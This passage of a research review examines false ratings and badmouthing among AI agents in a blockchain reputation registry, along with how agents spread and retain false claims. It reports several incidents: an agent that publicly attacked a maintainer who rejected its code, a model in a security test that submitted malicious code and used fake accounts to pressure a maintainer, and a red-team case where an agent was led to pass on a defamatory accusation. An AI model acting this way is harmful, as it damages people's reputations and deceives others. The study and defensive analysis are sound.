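For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

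| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reporting accounts flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
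| Ratings from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 of them, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent if its attached file included a proof of payment or identified a task. Almost no ratings had either. In a typical case, recorded in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an account gave an agent on Ethereum a score of 100 for privacy on 6 February 2026, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment doesn't describe any job the agent did.

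A reporter might have hired the agent without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether the reporters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. x402 lets programs pay for individual web requests, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of the reporters had made such a payment, and they gave 5.1% of the ratings. The check could have overcounted clients because it included payments to anyone, not just to the rated agent. However, it would have missed clients who paid by another method or used a free service.

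On Base, 92.6% of the 770 ratings with a proof of payment came from flagged accounts, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody verifies the proofs, so a reporter can enter anything. Many of the payments seem to have happened, though. The researchers matched the payment codes in 669 records to actual transactions, and in 668 cases the money had gone to the same escrow service for agent jobs. But a real payment doesn't show that the reporter is independent, because one party can own both the client and the agent it pays.

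It is also unclear how many of the reporters are AI agents. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined the ratings on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that registered agents rarely rated one another and most ratings came from ordinary accounts. OB-David concludes that the system is not yet a trust network among agents. But a language-model agent can send ratings from an ordinary account without registering, and agents may also exchange opinions elsewhere. The records can show how vulnerable agents are to badmouthing, but they reveal little about whether language models choose to do it.

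### How cheaply a false rating can move a score

The only charge for sending a rating is the blockchain's transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many ratings of 100 would raise each agent's mean to 90, using only tags that appeared to follow a scale of 0 to 100. For the median agent on each blockchain, one rating was enough, at a cost of $0.0027 to $0.055. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

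Scores are easy to lower because agents have few ratings. The average rated agent has two on Ethereum and about four on Base.

A long record gives little protection either, because the registry sets almost no lower limit on ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to 0. Nobody has carried out this attack on it, and a relying agent could defeat the attack by ignoring values outside the expected range. An attacker restricted to ratings of 0 would need 387 of them to bring the same agent's mean below 80, which would cost about $1 at the median price on Base.

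At these prices, badmouthing can be profitable even when most of the benefit goes to other sellers. In the earlier example with 21 translators, Cedar lost money because the attack brought in only $6. On Base, ten false ratings cost less than 3 cents, and ERC-8004 doesn't require reporters to put up a deposit, so the attack would earn Cedar nearly the full $6.

So far, however, there seems to be little business for an attacker to take. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the average agent $16.74. Xiong and colleagues note that 70 cents is 259 times the cost of a rating. But an attacker would gain only part of a target's future business, not everything the target had already earned, and even 70 cents over three months would hardly be worth the time spent planning an attack. The true amounts are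 probably higher, since the researchers left out payments to shared wallets and through escrow.

The low fees also help a target of badmouthing start again. According to ChaosChain, registering a new agent takes about 180,000 units of gas, the measure of computing work on which fees depend, compared with 150,000 for a rating. If Birch had only a few good ratings to lose, it could escape the false ones by registering again, for little more than the fee for a single rating. A translator with true complaints against it could escape them the same way.

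### What the flagged reporters did

A new account usually can't pay transaction fees until another account sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reporter's account to the first account that had funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reporters whose funding went back to the same source.

This method can flag unrelated clients. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain), but a currency exchange or an agent platform may fund many customers from one ordinary account. The method can also miss Sybil identities if their owner funds each one from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore rough estimates of coordination, and they don't measure how many ratings were false.

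The behaviour of some groups of accounts makes coordination much more likely, and two cases look like ballot stuffing. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. On Ethereum, nine accounts that shared a funder sent 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of these ratings were scores of 100.

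A group of 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain sent 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. At the median price, these ratings would have cost about $92. The group gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings and most often used the tags "personality" and "fragment". The repetition suggests automated reports, but a score of 70 could be mild praise or mild criticism.

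### When flagged ratings lowered a score

Xiong and colleagues recalculated each agent's mean rating after excluding ratings from flagged accounts. This left 77.9% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

The table covers the agents rated by both flagged and unflagged accounts. A positive number means the flagged ratings raised an agent's score, and a negative number means they lowered it.

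| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with both kinds of rating | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median effect of flagged ratings, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Mean effect | +10.9 | −11.5 | −5.2 |
| Median effect, agents with a valid file and a service | +15.9 | −7.1 | 0.0 |
| Median effect, agents with a valid file but no service | −33.5 | −10.0 | −14.6 |

Flagged accounts lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, so groups of accounts with a common funder can lower the scores that other agents see. The table doesn't show who controlled those groups or whether they meant to harm anyone.

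The group that usually gave 70 may explain part of the fall. If an agent has one independent rating of 80 and the group adds seven ratings of 70, the agent's mean drops from 80 to 71.25. Someone trying to ruin the agent's reputation could have sent zeros for the same price. The group may instead have been trying to make the registry look busy, or testing software that always gave similar scores.

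The lower rows are also evidence against a profit motive for badmouthing. On each blockchain, flagged ratings harmed agents without a listed service more than agents with one, and a seller has little reason to attack an agent that nobody can hire. This evidence is limited because the researchers checked for services only at the end of the period, and the −33.5 on Ethereum comes from 13 agents.

Some of the negative effects may not reflect criticism. Base had 2,946 records with the tag "trade" and a value of 0, and 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" and a value of 1. In a plain average, both count as very low scores out of 100, though a vouch is presumably favourable. If flagged accounts sent many of these records, the average would fall without anyone having complained.

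The recalculated scores aren't a reliable measure of quality either. Unflagged reporters can also be biased or mistaken, and most of them gave no evidence that they had dealt with the agent they rated. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found a correlation of only 0.05, so a low score on one blockchain doesn't predict a low score on the other.

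Researchers could look for badmouthing more directly, much as Mayzlin and colleagues did with hotels. They would need to check whether agents receive more low ratings when a close competitor enters the market, whether the reporters' funding traces back to that competitor's owner, and whether clients then move to the competitor. Some of this is possible because the registry's funding records are public, whereas the hotel researchers had no similar records from TripAdvisor.

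### Changes that would make badmouthing harder

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each tag a fixed scale, replacing the mean with a median or a mean that drops extreme values, and limiting how much one account can contribute. On Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and the mean counts every rating. Some developers have already made similar changes. Nuwa, a modified version of the registry, restricts ratings to 0–100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score instead of using the registry's mean.

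The researchers also recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task. This would make badmouthing more expensive than ballot stuffing. Cedar's operator could pay Cedar through a fake client and lose only the fees, but to post a false rating of Birch, it would have to pay Birch.

Another proposal is to limit the total influence of accounts with a common funder. The 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain might then count as one reporter. But if a platform had funded the accounts of 20 honest clients, their complaints would also count as one.

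In the public discussion of the standard, one participant suggested that sellers put up a deposit and lose part of it whenever a majority of independent judges uphold a complaint. This would give sellers a stronger reason to do good work, but it would also make false complaints more damaging, because Birch could lose deposit money as well as clients. The system would also need judges that Cedar's operator couldn't control.

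None of these changes would stop a client that posts only Birch's two late deliveries.

### Written reports and attacks by agents

ERC-8004's averages use only numbers, but agents also publish written judgements. On agent.reviews, a site from October 2026, agents review software to help other agents choose tools. Another agent can check a claim that a program crashes on large files by running the program, but it can't check a claim that the developer neglects small customers that way.

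Agents have also attacked people, or helped others do so. Three incidents from 2026 partly resemble badmouthing, but none involved an agent badmouthing a commercial rival.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents with email accounts, persistent memory and access to a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. In one of the eleven resulting case studies, a researcher got an agent to pass a defamatory accusation about an individual to other agents.

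The agent had no customers to win by spreading the accusation. The case shows that a person can use someone else's agent to deliver an attack, so Cedar's operator could badmouth Birch through an agent with no visible connection to Cedar. It doesn't show how often this would work, because the researchers were looking for individual failures and didn't measure their frequency. Shapira and colleagues also report that the agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently.

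In February 2026, an agent published a blog post personally attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent submitted, and the post blamed his decision on prejudice and insecurity. The post was public, so people who might later work with Shambaugh could read it. The agent's anonymous operator later denied telling it to write the post. If that is true, the attack was the agent's own idea, but outsiders can't easily verify the denial.

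The post was closer to retaliation than to competition. Like an eBay seller answering a complaint with a negative rating, the agent attacked someone who had rejected its work. Like the later attackers in Ng and Shen's market, it also combined a real event, the rejection, with an accusation about motive that readers couldn't check.

The third incident took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had set up the test with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It said nobody was harmed.

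The model sent the messages to the maintainer to try to influence the maintainer's own decision, whereas a badmouther tries to turn other people against the target. But the fake accounts were Sybil identities, which a badmouther could also use. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

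## What differs between AI agents' reports and human rumour

Raters in older simulations follow a script and send numerical ratings. People who spread a rumour use words, and they usually know both the listener and the target. A language-model agent can write as fluently as a person, but it may have no relationship with anyone involved. Research on ratings and research on gossip each describe part of its behaviour.

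### Whether a chatbot can gossip

In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots can gossip. They define gossip as requiring a speaker, a hearer and an absent person it is about. It goes beyond common knowledge and typically accuses the absent person of breaking a norm. It also tends to feel private, as if the speaker were sharing it to grow closer to the hearer. Greenslade-Yeats, a management researcher who reviewed 184 academic articles on gossip, gives a traditional definition that requires an absent person, a judgement and an informal setting, but no bond between speaker and hearer.

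Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter. In 2023 Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and Microsoft then restricted it. Other companies' chatbots later described Roose unfavourably. Google's Gemini mentioned sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs of criticism ending "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler see this partly as gossip between bots. AI researchers think discussions of Sydney entered other models' training data, and as far as Krueger and Osler know, no human commentator had made the same accusations.

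However, they don't trace any accusation from one chatbot to another. Models trained on the same articles could have produced similar judgements without any text from other chatbots.

Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral" because it lacks a check that limits human gossip. People enjoy a juicy story, but a speaker who tells an absurd one loses the listener's trust. Krueger and Osler argue that nothing similar stops a claim from becoming more extreme as bots repeat it, and that it can spread without any person noticing.

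One objection to calling chatbots' reports gossip is that gossip requires intentions or social bonds. People gossip to make friends or hurt rivals, and a chatbot may have no such aims or relationships. Krueger and Osler accept that chatbots lack these motives. For gossip with users, they answer that companies give chatbots friendly voices and memory features so that users feel a connection. They admit that this answer doesn't work for gossip between two bots. In that case they rely on its similar structure to human gossip and on the harm it can do, since a person whom chatbots describe as dishonest may lose a job regardless of what produced the description.

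The disagreement matters because badmouthing is, by definition, meant to lower the target's standing. An agent that repeats an unfair story about Birch without that aim is not badmouthing Birch, but Cedar's operator may have started the story with that aim. Krueger and Osler expect people to feed gossip to bots in this way.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the claim that nothing checks a story between bots. In its experiment, one agent promoted an invented claim to five others, for example that a non-existent product belonged to a certain category. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and could search a simulated web and add articles to it. Four Qwen models accepted the most plausible claims 97.8% of the time and impossible ones 82.4%, so plausibility made only a small difference.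 The claims weren't accusations, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would believe an accusation about Birch as readily.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares people, scripted raters in older simulations, and language-model agents. The words in brackets give the basis for each entry. "Design" means that researchers built the feature into their simulations.

| Point | People | Scripted raters | Language-model agents |
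|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new identity | High among acquaintances, low online (reasoning) | Set by the experimenter, often zero (design) | A few cents or less in public registries (records) |
| Risk if caught | Retaliation, as on eBay (records); loss of trust (reasoning) | Less weight for later ratings (design) | Penalties alone did little to change conduct (experiment) |
| Independence of listeners | Friends follow the first reply (observation); people judging alone share fewer errors than models (experiment) | Honest raters don't influence one another (design) | Models share errors even when judging alone (experiment) |
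| Duration and retelling | Rumours can change in retelling (reasoning) and outlast a correction (experiment) | The number stays the same, though its weight may fall (design) | False beliefs outlast their source (experiment); exaggeration in retelling is a conjecture (reasoning) |
| Checking a record | Comments influence people who can see the record (experiment) | Filters use other ratings or the buyer's own experience (design) | Records help more against checkable lies than against claims about motive (experiment) |
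| Effect of exclusion | More anxiety and depression (survey) | A lower score or fewer sales (design) | Lost trade or removal (experiment); no evidence of further effects |

### New identities and the risk of being caught

New identities are often easy to create in online markets, for both people and agents. A language model mainly reduces the work of using them, because it can write ten different reports of the same invented failure in seconds.

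A person caught spreading lies may lose the trust of friends and colleagues, but an agent with a disposable account has no such trust to lose. In the experiments with complaints, penalties alone did little to change how agents behaved.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots' speech creates responsibility gaps, where nobody can rightly be held accountable. If Cedar's operator orders false ratings, the operator is responsible, so there is no gap. The problem is more serious when an agent invents an accusation that nobody asked for.

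### Listeners that make the same mistakes

Majority filters and juries work best when honest judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

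The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used earlier for juries, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

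Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models and people in forecasting. Three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among people.

Eder and Enke's pupils heard one another first, so these figures don't show that people who gossip judge independently. Hiding earlier ratings can stop raters from copying one another, but it won't help with mistakes that models share before they read any ratings.

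A small calculation shows how shared mistakes weaken a majority filter. Suppose each client agent has a 30% chance of misjudging one of Birch's translations, perhaps because it contains a correct but unusual legal term. With probability ρ, all the clients share a single judgement. Otherwise each judges independently. The correlation between any two clients' errors is then ρ. If M is the chance that a majority of independent clients would be wrong, the overall chance is

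0.3ρ + (1 − ρ)M.

| Number of clients | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| 99 | under 0.01% | 11.7% |

Adding clients makes a wrong majority very unlikely if their errors are independent, but if their errors are correlated, the chance of a wrong majority never falls below 11.7%. When all the clients make the same mistake, the filter has no accurate ratings to keep.

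Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a complaint about Birch is equally likely to be true or false, and each agent judges it correctly 70% of the time. If one agent accepts the complaint, it has a 70% chance of being true. If ten independent agents accept it, the chance is 99.98%. With a correlation of 0.39 in this model, the chance after ten acceptances is only 71%.

The model is extreme because the agents' judgements are either identical or unrelated. Kohli's nine models did better, with each right about 68% of the time on average and 91% of the time when they all agreed.

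Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined whether pairing models from different families helps. They give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Researchers tested 15 open models using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

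The formula helps explain why mixing model families helps so little. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 16.6% of false claims are accepted by both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 25% lowers it to 13%.

More accurate models are worth having, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more closely correlated. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models gave the right answer 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

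For an attacker, a complaint that exploits a shared mistake can do the work of many fake accounts.

### Earlier opinions and visible names

Agents can also influence one another through what they write. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer questions, read the views of six named people and answer again. On questions about common misconceptions, a classifier measured how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. Support averaged 14.2% when the models answered again without reading any views. It rose to 32.6% after six wrong views but fell only to 9.0% after six correct ones.

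Attributing views to named people also lowered the average quality of the revised answers, by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Repeating the same text six times without names had almost no effect. Hess and Hagen similarly found that extra witnesses affected readers' belief in gossip much more than repetition did.

Guerra and colleagues then had six models rate the same answers with and without seeing the six views. On the misconception questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the visible views were correct and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed. Reading earlier reviews of Birch may therefore change how a client agent rates the same translation. The direction of the change may depend on the agent's model, so a marketplace couldn't remove this bias with one standard correction.

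*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found that a formula from research on human opinion closely describes how AI agents in a group influence one another. In a simplified version, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own first opinion and its neighbours' current opinions. Suppose five client agents initially rate Birch 0.9 out of 1, and an ally of Cedar joins their discussion and always says 0. The clients settle at 0.75 if each gives its own first opinion a weight of one half, and at 0.32 if each gives it a weight of one tenth. One persistent critic can therefore greatly lower a rating when listeners defer to the group, whether the listeners are agents or people.

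Ratings can also depend on whose work the rater thinks it is judging. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models answer 420 questions and rate one another's answers from 1 to 10. Showing the names of the models raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Most models also rated their own answers higher than the other models did. Still, on the same kind of misconception questions, a model's average score from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy.

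In a marketplace, Birch's rating might therefore depend partly on which company's model Birch runs on. This would be unfair to Birch, but it wouldn't be badmouthing unless the rater meant to lower Birch's standing. The models in this experiment could have improved their own rank by marking others down, and those that scored higher tended to give lower scores (correlation −0.69). But with only 12 models, this is weak evidence of rivalry. High-scoring models may have had stricter standards, and the best model rated a slightly weaker set of answers because its own didn't count.

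People believe an accusation somewhat less when it comes from a competitor. Neither Guerra and colleagues nor Margalit and colleagues tested whether models do the same.

### How long a false report lasts

Agents can retell a report in messages and store it in memory. When Yu and colleagues asked ten models directly about the invented claims, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds of messages, searches and stored memories, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average, 35%, and Qwen3-32B the highest, 95%. The original web pages didn't mention the invented things, so the agents had no record that could disprove the claims.

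After five rounds, the researchers also removed the agent that promoted the claim, but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. In tests with two small models, acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. The accusation against Birch could also persist if Cedar's ally stopped making it or lost its account.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with models that included GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5. Five agents had each seen part of a story in which someone moved an object several times, and they had to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one lied, this fell to 14.2%. The liar had witnessed the last move, so part of the drop may come from losing an honest witness.

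The other agents adopted the false testimony more readily than the true version. They cited it, then cited messages that had cited it, and kept doing so after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own reduced the number of wrong majorities without increasing the number of right ones.

Stored reports can also change as an agent updates its memory. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The claim survived several updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. Another mistake, about the agent's location, disappeared and later returned. A single example can't show how common such errors are. These experiments also didn't measure whether accusations become harsher in retelling, so Krueger and Osler's prediction that they will is still a conjecture.

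### Whether corrections reach those who acted

Yu and colleagues compared several remedies. Without any, 84.4% of agents accepted the claims. Reminding agents from the start to think independently reduced acceptance to 79.7%. Once the agent promoting a claim had left, adding articles that refuted it reduced acceptance to 57.1%. Sending a correction to every agent worked best, but 27.8% still accepted the claims.

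A public reply under a false rating of Birch, like a refuting article, helps only if agents find it. The marketplace could do better by recording which agents looked up the rating and sending each of them the correction.

Even then, the agents may already have acted. Suppose a client agent reads a false complaint, records in its notes that Birch misses deadlines, decides to use Cedar for urgent leases and signs a month's contract. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that fixing a stored record doesn't by itself repair the summaries and actions that came from it. If the client has shared its notes, other agents may hold copies too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes deleting every such copy as an open problem.

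Within one agent's memory, the task may be easier. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) explains that a correction doesn't change every conclusion that drew on the mistake. If the client would have dropped Birch over its price anyway, the decision stands. In the tests, a language model recorded only the memories that supported each conclusion. These links covered about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected memory, but 95–100% of those that needed repair. An agent that records its reasons could therefore find most of the decisions it needs to reconsider. It must then use the correction. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) shows that an agent can still answer wrongly if its memory system identifies the current fact but presents it badly.

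People also find it hard to discard false information. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a paper on conformity in language models, cites 1994 psychology research on the continued influence effect, in which misinformation in memory affects later inferences. An agent's memory differs from a person's in that its operator can inspect and edit it directly.

### When the record is right and the listener is wrong

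An accurate log protects Birch only if clients use it. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents received a false statement about a batch of goods that had never existed. Agents set to trust the source took between 837 and 961 actions per run because of it. The simulation's own record of events never included the statement as fact, but the agents still acted on it. Similarly, the marketplace's delivery log could stay accurate while clients avoided Birch for months.

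Requiring a second source before a shared memory accepts a report may not help much either. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that acceptance depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true.

### What exclusion does to the target

The experiments with agents measured lost trade, lost earnings and removal, but nothing like the anxiety and depression that Faris and colleagues found among victimised pupils. Krueger and Osler assume that chatbots aren't conscious. If they are right, only Birch's owners and anyone who depends on the owners' income suffer when clients avoid Birch.

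Exclusion can be more complete for an agent than for a pupil, who still comes to class and can make other friends. An operator can cut Birch off from every client at once. But Birch may be able to start again under a new name.

People can't do this, and agents' reports can be about people. Krueger and Osler warn that such reports could lead employers, landlords or insurers to reject someone who never learns why. They also describe a man in his thirties who had briefly been in prison as a juvenile. The record was accurate, but anyone who searched for his name could find it, and he lost jobs and relationships because of it.
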